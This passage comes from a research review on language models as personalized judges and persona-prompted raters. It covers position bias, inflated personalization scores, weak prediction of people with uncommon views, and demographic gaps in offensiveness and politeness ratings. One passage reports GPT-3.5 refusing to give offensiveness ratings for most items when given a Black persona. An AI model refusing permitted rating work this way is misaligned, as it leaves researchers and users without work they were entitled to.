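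The order of the conversations also affected the verdict. GPT-4o ranked the first conversation in its prompt best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%, while people did so 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had randomized the order, so this bias affected all four models equally and largely canceled out in the overall ranking, though not for individuals. A simulated population can therefore reproduce the average ranking even when many of its members are wrong.

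Judges do no better in a setting where general appeal helps less. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tests whether four judges can predict users' satisfaction with personalized "deep research" tools, which gather sources and write a report. The judges had the same context as the users, including their papers and highlights, plus six worked examples. For every output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, one chosen for its similar style. Always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time, and none of the judges beat that kind of baseline.

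### Newer judges and visible personalization

A judge may also mistake the appearance of personalization for actual personalization. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested this with five more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took facts about real users, such as an interest in machine learning, from the users' chatbot conversations and had models answer new questions with and without those facts. Judges and three paid annotators then compared the generic and personalized answers, scoring each pair from 1 (strongly prefer generic) to 5 (strongly prefer personalized).

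Like the people in Dong and colleagues' experiment, the annotators were making informed guesses about strangers, so the results show how closely judges agree with other readers, not with the users themselves.

| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with human average |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
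| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

The annotators saw no benefit in 54.6% of the personalized answers, and all five judges rated the answers more favorably than the annotators did. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest correlation with the annotators but also inflated its ratings the most. This is possible because correlation measures whether a judge puts the answers in a similar order to the annotators, and adding a point to every rating leaves the order unchanged.

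The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325, so a correlation of 0.376 is better than it sounds. By the standard formula for averages, the ratings of a fourth annotator who agreed with the others to the same extent would correlate with the three-person average at about 0.44. The best judges were somewhat worse than another human reader would probably be. With only 80 pairs of answers and 367 ratings from each annotator, small differences between judges mean little.

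Zhang and colleagues traced some of the inflation to answers that openly mention the user, such as those that open with "Given your interest in machine learning". Several open-weight judges rated these answers higher than answers with no mention. Human annotators rated the two almost equally, differing by 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 was close to the annotators, rating open mentions 0.07 points lower, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned the user more often in their own answers also rewarded such mentions more as judges, with a correlation of 0.90, though across only five models.

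The models also treated more of the persona as relevant than people did. In another part of the study, both judged whether a fact about the user should affect the answer to a given question. Human annotators judged that it should in about 20% of the 3,969 combinations, while the models did so in 40% to 60%. Qwen3-4B, a small model, counted a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

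Agreement was 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the annotators, and 0.30 between the models and the annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models therefore shared a standard of relevance that differed from the annotators'. A persona can change such a judge's verdicts a good deal without bringing them closer to those of the person it describes.

### High scores without any user information

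Spohn and colleagues demonstrate the problem most directly, by scoring responses from models that had no information about the user. Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 prompts without special instructions, then with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, then with an instruction to be warm. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B answered the same prompts without special instructions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored the responses from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for personalization. It scored personalization once with no user profile, once with a random list of traits, and once with a written persona.

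| Responses | Quality | Personalization, no profile | Personalization, random traits | Personalization, written persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, pretending to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

(Averages below 1 mean that some scores fell outside the stated scale.)

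The larger model's plain responses got higher personalization scores than the smaller model's in all three columns, although neither model had any information to personalize with. Pretending to know the user also raised the personalization score, from 1.90 to 8.89 when the judge had no profile, even though it lowered the quality score from 8.06 to 6.46. When the judge had a written persona to check the response against, the increase was much smaller, from 0.81 to 1.78, though the score still more than doubled.

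The experiment was limited to one judge and 100 prompts, and the judge rated personalization instead of predicting a choice. Quality is a legitimate clue to what someone will choose, so a judge that expects Ines to prefer the better-written response will often be right. But if a developer wants to know whether a response has been adapted to Ines, relying on writing quality produces a misleading score.

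The hidden random table in the *APM* benchmark avoids this problem. The reward for a response *y* is:

*r* = Σ *C*ⱼᵢ *a*ᵢ *J*ⱼ(*y*), summed over all traits *i* and qualities *j*

Here *a*ᵢ indicates whether the user has trait *i*, *J*ⱼ(*y*) is the judge's score for quality *j*, and *C*ⱼᵢ is the table's entry linking the two. Each entry has mean zero and is independent of the user, the prompt and any response written without information about the user. For such a response, the expected value of each term is therefore zero, however biased *J* may be.

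With general quality neutralized in this way, several personalization methods had little or no advantage over ignoring the user. Spohn and colleagues calculated the ratio of each method's wins to its losses against non-personalized responses, so a score of 1.00 means it won as often as it lost. With Llama 3.1 8B, two methods that retrieved information about similar users scored 0.99 and 0.98, and a method that learned a compact representation of the user's history scored 1.00.

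The best method trained a separate classifier to predict which style a user wanted, then put that style into the prompt. Its ratio was 1.40 with Llama and 1.79 with Qwen3.5-27B. When Spohn and colleagues gave Qwen the user's true strongest preference, the ratio rose to 2.88. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore lay in working out what the user wanted.

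## Are people with unusual opinions predicted worse?

Judges are usually less accurate for people who often disagree with the majority, and so are prediction methods that use no persona prompt. Some of the extra error comes from these people's careless or nearly arbitrary verdicts, which no judge could have predicted. The rest comes from mispredicting people whose views are real but uncommon.

### Annotators who depart from the consensus

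The most direct evidence comes from He and colleagues, who used four language models to predict real people's verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. The 32 annotators were professional data labelers trained in the task. Twenty-one judged harmlessness and 21 judged helpfulness, including ten who did both. Each made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200. Forty of a person's 100 judgments on a task formed a pool of examples for the prompt, and the other 60 were the test. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier, all from 2024 or 2025.

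Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight of the person's past judgments. Some prompts also included a transcript of the person explaining those judgments aloud while watching a replay of their screen. Others included a log of the person's clicks, scrolling and mouse movements, and some included both the transcript and the log. The first five rows below are averages over all four models.

| Basis of the prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
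|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and interaction log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and spoken reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past judgments, log and spoken reasoning | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight judgments with spoken reasoning | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| The person's own most frequent label, every time | about 50% | about 47% |

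Spoken reasoning improved predictions, while the log mostly made them worse. But annotators needed about five minutes to explain a judgment that took them about one minute to make.

He and colleagues recommend the setting in the second-to-last row. It beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. It also beat the rule that always predicts a person's most frequent label, although the method's average over all its settings did not. But the researchers chose this setting from 64 after seeing the test results, so its real advantage is probably smaller. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three of the 64 settings differed significantly from their unconditioned judge on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

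Accuracy for individual people ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. It was lower for people who disagreed more often with the majority of the other annotators, with a correlation of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. Squaring these correlations suggests that disagreement with the majority accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy between people on harmlessness and nearly half on helpfulness. With only 21 people per task, both estimates are rough.

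The same pattern appears within each person's verdicts. The judge was right on only 36% to 37% of items where the person disagreed with the majority. The paper's other figures imply that when the person agreed with the majority, it was right about 52% of the time on harmlessness and 58% on helpfulness. At these rates, the judge would be roughly five points less accurate on harmlessness, and six or seven on helpfulness, for someone who dissents on 40% of items than for someone who dissents on 10%. These gaps are much smaller than the spread between annotators, so something else must also make some people hard to predict.

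### Neutral verdicts

The judge's accuracy is also related to how often a person declines to choose. The judge correctly predicted only 36% of neutral verdicts on harmlessness and 24% on helpfulness, compared with 55% to 68% of verdicts that favored one answer. Its predictions tended to be less accurate for annotators who were neutral more often, with a correlation of −0.89 on helpfulness but only −0.27 on harmlessness, where neutral was the most common human verdict.

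The main obstacle is that the unconditioned judges almost never answered "neutral". On helpfulness, they did so at most 4.0% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the annotators, and the gap was wider on harmlessness. A person who is often neutral therefore disagrees with the model's default even when most other people are neutral too.

The prompt's design may also have made neutrality hard to learn. The judge first predicted whether the person had a preference, and then which answer they preferred. For the first step, He and colleagues picked examples that were, as far as possible, half neutral and half not, so the mix didn't show how often that person was usually neutral. The most-frequent-label rule relies on this information, which may be why the judge did no better than the rule on average. "Neutral" can also cover several states of mind, such as finding both answers good, finding both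 bad, or being unable to decide, and the study did not distinguish them.

Giving neutral verdicts seems to be a lasting habit. Among the ten people who did both tasks, the rate of neutral verdicts on one correlated at 0.73 with the rate on the other. But this habit doesn't fully explain why dissenters are hard to predict. After He and colleagues adjusted for it, dissent still correlated with accuracy at −0.58 on harmlessness and −0.43 on helpfulness, although the helpfulness correlation narrowly missed statistical significance.

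The average gains reported for adding examples are small because they combine large gains for the annotators whom the default fits worst with small losses for the rest. On harmlessness, the unconditioned judges matched seven of the 21 annotators on 40% of items or fewer, averaged over the four models. Adding examples raised accuracy for all seven, by an average of about 16 points, and lowered it by an average of about four points for the other 14. Accuracy for one annotator rose from 12% to 53%. On helpfulness, the five annotators at or below 40% gained about ten points on average, and the other 16 lost about one.

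Some of that benefit is chance, since people with an unluckily low score in one test tend to score higher in the next. Much of the rest probably comes from the judge answering "neutral" more often for everyone when half the examples are neutral. This improves predictions for people who are often neutral and worsens them for those who rarely are.

### Real disagreement or noise?

Careless annotators also disagree with everyone else, and no judge could predict them well. Evidence from other kinds of model helps show how much of the problem is specific to judges.

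In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods on 46 English datasets, in which people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, sentiment or hatefulness. The methods learn from the texts and from people's past ratings; none asks a chatbot to answer as someone. For each text a person rated, the researchers calculated the share of other annotators who gave a different rating, and they averaged this into a disagreement score. They then fitted the following model, with each quantity on a standardized scale:

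error = *α* + *β*₁ × disagreement + *β*₂ × share of texts left unrated + *γ* × amount of test data

Each pairing of a method and a dataset has its own constant *α*, so a dataset that is hard for everyone does not distort the result. *β*₁ was positive and statistically significant, meaning that error rose with disagreement. *β*₂ was not significantly positive, so a shortage of data about the dissenters does not seem to be the explanation. Part of the result is due to some of the 15 methods predicting an average, which necessarily produces larger errors for people who are usually far from it.

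Ambiguous tasks make the gap larger. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how individual crowd workers would label the link between two sentences, for example as a reason or a contrast. With 17 possible labels, the model was right 25% of the time for the workers who agreed least with others, and 44% to 46% of the time for the rest. With five broad labels, it was right 81% of the time for the workers who agreed least, and 83% to 85% for the rest. Disagreement on this task has little to do with values. Yung and colleagues attribute much of it to sentences that are hard to interpret, which people label inconsistently, and warn that some of it is error.

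People's wishes about how a chatbot should behave look more stable than that. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the statements they had written about this two years earlier, and 92.0% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with one's own words is easier than making the same judgment twice, so this is only indirect evidence about how consistently people judge particular answers. Still, the result makes it unlikely that unusual preferences are mostly temporary.

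### Predicting a person's values

Surveys allow a larger test, because they record many opinions from the same person. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used the World Values Survey, with 93,279 respondents from more than 70 countries. They turned its answers into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, a model read up to 200 statements the person had endorsed, then predicted which statements they would endorse on other questions. The coarse version of the test distinguished only the direction of an answer, such as feeling secure or insecure, while the fine version kept the original degrees, such as "very" and "quite".

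| Prediction method | Coarse answers | Fine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training on survey answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

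Even with 200 of a person's own statements, GPT-4o did slightly worse than a rule that gives everyone in the world the same answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten untrained models, got 64.7% of the coarse answers right, also slightly below the rule's score. On fine answers, GPT-4o did worse with the statements than with demographics alone.

The information did move GPT-4o away from its default on some topics. On religious values, its accuracy rose from 37.2% without information to 72.8% with the statements. On economic values, its accuracy barely changed, from 58.3% to 58.0%. One likely reason is that a person's religious answers are closely related, so a few of them can be used to predict the others, whereas views on competition or income equality are harder to infer from the rest of a questionnaire.

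The trained Llama model's score shows that the statements contain more information than GPT-4o used. It also proves that the model got some minority answers right. The worldwide rule is wrong on the 35.0% of coarse answers that differ from the most common one. Even if the trained model got all the other answers right, it needed at least 28% of these to reach 74.7%. GPT-4o scored lower than the rule, so it could have reached its total without getting any of them right.

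*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) later found similar limits. It compared simulated people built from an individual's complete survey record with others built from demographics alone. The full record raised accuracy only from 0.746 to 0.748, on a measure where random answers scored 0.629. It did help the model reproduce differences between people, as measured by correlation, but the simulated people still varied less than the real ones. Someone with an extreme view is therefore likely to have a simulated counterpart with a milder one.

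In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), a model predicted individual answers to a large US election survey. It was 95.0% accurate on whether people were registered to vote. On the 2024 presidential vote and on what the United States should do about the conflict in Gaza, it gave nearly the same answer for every respondent, whatever their demographics, which makes it wrong about almost everyone who holds a different view. On 40 of the 133 questions, its predictions contained no useful information about how individuals differed.

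A good average can hide this kind of failure. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each of them. When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its scores for openness to experience were off by an average of 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population sample. But GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter, for whom the random scores were more accurate.

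Most people in the sample rated themselves as very open, with a median of 4.25, so a model that predicts high openness for everyone will look accurate. Two smaller models that were given no posts had an average error of 0.47, slightly lower than GPT-4's with the posts. On agreeableness, however, having the posts improved GPT-4's scores, especially for the least agreeable people.

### Opinions that do not fit the group

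An opinion can also be unusual for its holder's group but not in general. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who wants more military spending. Such people are common in the Pew survey data they analyzed, where 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

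Liu and colleagues tested whether models could write as people with unusual opinions. Each persona combined a group (liberal or conservative, Black or White, male or female) with an opinion on which that group and its counterpart differed strongly. Seven models each wrote 50 statements per persona. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's opinion or the opposite one, and its judgments closely matched those of human raters. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the persona's opinion.

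| Topic of the opinion | No group named | Group that usually holds it | Group that seldom holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, steerability was 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones, and the gap was widest in politics. GPT-3.5 always wrote in favor of the stated political opinion when it fitted the group, but only 83.5% of the time when it did not. It showed no such gap on gender.

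Each opinion appeared with both groups in a pair, so the gap can't be due to some opinions being harder to express. The models had little trouble expressing the opinions when the prompt named no group, and naming a group that usually holds the opinion made almost no difference. Naming a group that seldom holds it made the models more likely to argue the opposite of the stated opinion. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralize from the group's usual views. The models' own survey answers predicted which side they would argue more readily in 51.5% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

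A judge can receive the same kind of persona. Suppose it has to predict which of two answers about the defense budget a liberal who wants more military spending would prefer. The word "liberal" and the stated opinion suggest different answers, which is the same conflict that misled the writing models.

The size of the effect may be quite different for judges. A judge only has to recognize which answer fits the opinion, not write an argument for it, and GPT-4 was good at recognizing which side a statement supported. But judging is harder in other ways. The writing models only had to repeat an opinion in the prompt, whereas a judge often has to infer from that opinion what the person would think of an answer on another subject. It also has to weigh the opinion against qualities such as clarity and accuracy. Steerability measures whether a model follows its instructions, while a judge's accuracy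 depends on what a real person chose, so a steerability of 75.9 doesn't mean that a judge would be wrong about a quarter of such people.

The models in this experiment are also old. Apart from GPT-3.5, they are all versions of Llama 2. The problem has not gone away, since *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method specifically for such personas. Models also represent unusual opinions less well in a writing task without role-play. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 people's opinions on a policy question. The summaries represented people less well if they thought their view differed from that of most Americans.

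Multiple-choice surveys are closer to judging, because the model picks from fixed options instead of writing. Group labels can also have too much influence in these surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports the same problem: simulated respondents follow the party line from issue to issue, while most real people's opinions are only loosely connected. Conservatives with liberal views on gender roles are not unusual in the real data, but a model that relies this heavily on political labels will usually mispredict their views.

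## Does persona prompting work worse for underrepresented groups?

Persona prompting works worse for some but not all underrepresented groups, most clearly for Black raters when a model judges how offensive a comment is. It also works worse for at least one advantaged group.

Santurkar and colleagues found an early sign of the problem in 2023. They used persona prompts to steer nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs toward 22 groups, such as Republicans, Asian Americans and Jewish Americans, on 500 highly contentious questions from OpinionQA. Most of the models gave answers somewhat closer to those of the group. But the improvement was usually similar for every group, so the prompts did not close any of the gaps in how well the models matched different groups.

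Even the modest improvements are generous estimates, because for each question the researchers kept whichever of three persona wordings came closest to the group's real answers. Choosing the wording this way requires already knowing those answers.

Without a persona, all nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 or over, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the workers whose feedback OpenAI used to train an earlier model were over 65. The nine models are long obsolete, and answering a survey is not the same as judging a text. Still, the experiment shows the need to ask separately whether the default fits a group badly and whether a persona helps that group less than it helps others.

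### Twenty-three judges and 971 raters

In August 2026, Occhipinti and colleagues put both questions to judges. They tested 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Twelve were instruct models and 11 were base models. The human ratings came from three tasks, each with a five-point scale:

| Task | Texts | Ratings | Raters |
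|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 12,489 | 251 |
| Politeness of workplace emails | 3,718 | 23,896 | 483 |
| Intimacy of Twitter posts | 1,992 | 11,355 | 237 |
| Total | 7,210 | 47,740 | 971 |

(The paper prints a total of 43,402 ratings, but its figures for the three tasks add up to 47,740.)

Each judge rated every text once without a persona, then again with personas that named one or two attributes (gender, age, race or education), such as a Black woman. The researchers stopped at two because narrower groups have too few raters per text. For each group, they calculated *s*, the similarity between the judge's ratings and the group's actual ratings, and Δ*s*, the change in *s* when the judge receives the persona. This gave about 268,000 text-group pairs for each model.

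The researchers left out Hispanic raters, non-binary raters, people who had not finished high school and people aged 70 or over because the data contained too few of them. The results therefore don't cover the least represented groups.

### Whom the judges match without a persona

Across the three tasks combined, judges without a persona matched White and college-educated raters best. For instruct models, *s* was on average 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters, which is equivalent to moving about 19% of the judge's probability by one point on a five-point scale. The judges matched men and women about equally well, with average gaps below 0.01. Most instruct models matched the youngest raters best.

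Under density matching, which keeps one randomly chosen rater per group and text, the racial gaps shrank but kept their direction in every instruct model. The lead of college-educated raters reversed in two of those models.

When the tasks are separated, the models' default leans toward White raters fairly consistently, but its lean on education depends on the task. All 12 instruct models matched White raters better than Black raters on politeness and intimacy, but only nine did so on offensiveness, where the average gap was 0.023. On politeness, half of the models matched Asian raters best of the three racial groups. All 12 were closest to college-educated raters on politeness, but nine were closest to raters with a high-school education or less on offensiveness.

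### What changes when the judge gets a persona

Adding a persona made almost no difference to the instruct models on average. It helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. This average conceals opposite effects on different groups:

| Persona | Δ*s*, all three tasks | Δ*s*, offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.033 | −0.074 |
| Black woman | −0.036 | −0.087 |
| Black man | −0.019 | negative |
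| Asian | negative | −0.035 |
| Woman | negative | −0.035 |

The judges' ratings moved slightly closer to those of White raters and men. For White men, Δ*s* was +0.009 over the three tasks, equivalent to moving less than 4% of the probability by one scale point in the right direction. The loss for Black women on offensiveness was equivalent to moving about 35% of the probability by one scale point in the wrong direction.

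On offensiveness, the persona made the racial gap much wider. Without it, the judges were 0.023 closer to White raters than to Black raters. The persona lowered the score for Black raters by 0.074, which makes the gap about 0.10, roughly four times as large, even if the score for White raters did not rise.

On offensiveness, these judges, when given a Black persona, raised their ratings by more than Black raters' real ratings differ from the average. This is a different failure from regression to the default, because a judge that ignored the persona would have a Δ*s* of zero. Base models did not show this split between groups, since personas improved their match with nearly every group.

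The pattern is much weaker on the other two tasks. On intimacy, Black raters were the only group with a reliable loss (−0.018), and on politeness no minority group had a loss. The overall loss for Black raters (−0.033) is an average over the three tasks, and offensiveness accounts for about three-quarters of it.

Combining two attributes does not simply add their effects. On offensiveness, the loss for the Black woman persona was 0.087, less than 0.109, the sum of the losses for the Black persona and the woman persona. Larger models were also no better at using a persona. Across all 23 models, size barely correlated with Δ*s* (0.016), though among instruct models it correlated strongly with overall match to raters (0.85).

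The gains for White raters and men also depended on the wording. When Occhipinti and colleagues presented the persona as an interview, Δ*s* for instruct models was negative for all 16 single-attribute groups. For Black raters it fell by 0.008, from −0.027 to −0.035, while the average across groups fell by 0.020. (The starting figure is −0.027 rather than −0.033, probably because this comparison included one more model.) The interview wording therefore reduced the inequality somewhat, but only by making the persona less useful for the other groups. The loss for Black raters is the more robust finding because it appeared with both wordings.

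### Scarce, disadvantaged, or both?

The results for education don't fit a pattern of personas helping majorities and hurting minorities. Raters with a high-school education gained from personas, while those with a graduate degree lost. College-educated raters gained on *s* but not on mode accuracy, which compares only the most likely ratings.

Scarcity in the data could explain the results for education. In the samples that Schäfer and colleagues drew from the same offensiveness and politeness data, people with graduate degrees supplied about 19% of the ratings, and people whose education ended with a high-school diploma supplied about 30%. But scarcity can't explain the results for gender, because women supplied half of the ratings and still fared worse. Without a persona, the judges had also matched women's ratings as well as men's, so women had no disadvantage for the persona to correct.

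Unlike scarcity in the data, social disadvantage fits the losses for women, but it doesn't fit those for people with graduate degrees. Black raters are both socially disadvantaged and scarce in the data, with about 12% of the ratings, so their losses fit either explanation. Underrepresentation is therefore a poor guide to whether a persona will help a group.

### Commercial models

The offensiveness and politeness ratings come from POPQUORN, a dataset built to study how ratings vary with the background of US raters. Occhipinti and colleagues did not include commercial models, but two other teams used POPQUORN to test them.

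Schäfer and colleagues measured how far the default ratings of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were from those of individual raters. The models' ratings were further from those of Black raters than from those of comparable White raters, by 0.19 to 0.22 points on offensiveness and 0.14 to 0.15 points on politeness. They found no significant difference between men and women, or between Hispanic and White raters. The distance on offensiveness also grew by about 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age. Allowing for rounding, that is between 0.2 and 0.6 points over 40 years, so age may matter as much as race.

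However, these demographic attributes together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in distance. The models were often far from White raters and often close to Black ones, so a person's demographics do little to predict how well the default will fit them.

This experiment can't show whether personas help, because it measured how far a persona moved the models' ratings from their defaults, not whether the ratings moved toward the group's own. On offensiveness, GPT-4o's ratings moved by an average of 0.22 points for Black personas and 0.18 for White ones. Irrelevant details such as height and zodiac sign moved them by 0.20 to 0.29.

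Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, did compare the results with real ratings. They tested nine models, including several that they added after the first version of the paper. Instead of asking the model to play a role, the prompt asked, for example, how offensive a Black person would find the text. The researchers then calculated how much this changed the model's distance from the group's average rating. These are the results on offensiveness for five of the models, in points on the five-point scale, where a negative number is an improvement:

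| Model | White persona | Black persona | Asian persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.097 | −0.177 | −0.108 |
| GPT-4 | +0.010 | +0.062 | −0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.059 | +0.061 | +0.004 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | −0.232 | +0.311 | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.062 | +0.266 | +0.110 |

The three open-weight models in the table became more accurate for White raters and less accurate for Black raters, the same split that Occhipinti and colleagues later found in newer models. A White persona improved predictions in eight of the nine models. A Black persona improved them in three, worsened them in three and made no significant difference in the other three.

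GPT-4 fits this pattern less well. On offensiveness, neither the White nor the Black persona changed its accuracy significantly. On politeness, personas raised its error by 0.128 points for Black raters but lowered it by 0.107 for Asian raters, so the effect can differ between racial minorities even within the same model and task.

GPT-3.5's large improvement for Black raters is misleading. With a Black persona, 71.1% of its answers on offensiveness were invalid, often because it refused to give a rating, compared with 23.1% with a White persona and 1.3% with none. The improvement was therefore measured on fewer than a third of the texts. A refusal is also a failure for someone who needs a judge, but an average over valid answers leaves it out. GPT-4's rate of invalid answers was 0.0% with every persona.

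Sun and colleagues also conclude that all nine models are closer to White raters by default. Their method exaggerates such gaps, because an average of a few ratings is noisier than an average of many. A typical text in the offensiveness data has about six White raters but only one or two Black raters, if any. Suppose individual ratings vary around each group's true average with a standard deviation of one point. A judge that predicted both true averages perfectly would still miss the average of six ratings by about 0.33 points and a single rating by about 0.80. The difference of 0.47 points is larger than any racial gap Sun and colleagues reported.

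This problem doesn't affect the figures in the table, because each compares two predictions with the same group average. It also doesn't affect the gaps that Schäfer and colleagues found, because they compared the models with individual ratings. Those gaps are better evidence that commercial models' defaults were closer to White raters in this dataset. These models are all old now, so the sizes of the gaps may be different in current models.

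### Reward models

Reward models can also serve as judges. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on survey questions from OpinionQA. Each model scored every possible answer *c* to a question *q*, and Elle converted the scores *r* into a distribution of opinions:

P(*c* | *q*) = exp(*r*(*q*, *c*)) / Σ exp(*r*(*q*, *c*′)), summed over all answers *c*′

Elle then compared this distribution with each demographic group's real answers and ranked the groups by how well each model matched them. The seven models produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

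Consistency across the reward models varied by attribute, with a correlation of 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. On race, where Occhipinti and colleagues found the largest gaps, the reward models showed only weak agreement in which groups they favored.

Some of the agreement may also come from the method. If a model gives all the answers similar scores, the formula produces a nearly even distribution, which best matches the groups whose opinions are most evenly spread. Several such models could therefore rank the groups similarly without having learned the same opinions.

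Elle tried steering the models with the three kinds of persona wording that Santurkar and colleagues used and found no evidence that any of them reliably improved the match with the target group. Most models did better without the persona. The changes were statistically detectable but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because personas did not work well in general, this is weak evidence that they work worse for underrepresented groups. One possible reason for the poor results is that reward models' training data usually don't describe the raters, so the models have had little chance to learn how to use a persona.

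These reward models favored different groups from the White, college-educated raters whom the open-weight judges matched best. The reward models, which date from 2023, scored opinions on social and political questions, while the judges rated the tone of short texts. The judges' results also varied by task, and on offensiveness they matched less-educated raters best. The two studies are good evidence that defaults favor some groups over others, but not that the same groups always benefit.

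### The case that demographics matter little

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, using three prompts and no personas. Two datasets were the POPQUORN offensiveness and politeness ratings, and the other two contained judgments of whether online comments were toxic. They recorded whether each human rater's label exactly matched the model's, then tested what predicted agreement.

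The best predictor by far was disagreement among the raters, which they measured with normalized entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) / log *n*

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of raters who chose label *x*, and *n* is the number of labels. The value is 0 if everyone chose the same label and 1 if the raters were evenly divided among all the labels. Demographics had much smaller effects. The probability of agreeing with one group instead of another ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.50 means no preference. At the top of that range, the odds of agreement are about 22% higher for the favored group, so a model that matched the other group's labels 50% of the time would match the favored group's about 55% of the time.

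Entropy matters partly because if half of the raters call a comment toxic and half do not, a model that gives one label must disagree with half of them, whoever they are. But a strong effect of entropy does not rule out an effect of demographics. Entropy helps predict which texts will produce disagreement, while demographics may help predict which raters the model will disagree with on the same text. When Brown and colleagues removed entropy from their analysis to check whether it was hiding demographic effects, the results barely changed, so the gaps they found really are small.

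The studies' findings largely agree on the data they share. The models Brown and colleagues tested leaned toward White raters on both offensiveness and politeness. They also agreed less with college-educated raters on offensiveness but more on politeness, as did most of the instruct models Occhipinti and colleagues tested. Both teams found small default gaps but disagree about how much these gaps matter.

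Brown and colleagues' methods would also miss some differences. Exact agreement treats a rating that is off by one point the same as one that is off by four. The analysis also groups all non-White raters together. In the politeness data, Black raters averaged 3.40 and Asian raters 3.20, on either side of the White average of 3.30, so combining them can cancel out real differences.

The two studies conflict more directly on whether models generally agree more with White raters. On one of the toxicity datasets, all three models agreed more with raters who were not White. This result is harder to interpret because the human raters applied a narrow definition of hate speech, while the models judged toxicity, which is broader. A group that labels more comments as hateful would match the broader standard more often, even if the models' judgments were not otherwise closer to its views. The result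 is still a good reason not to assume that language models always default to White raters' views.

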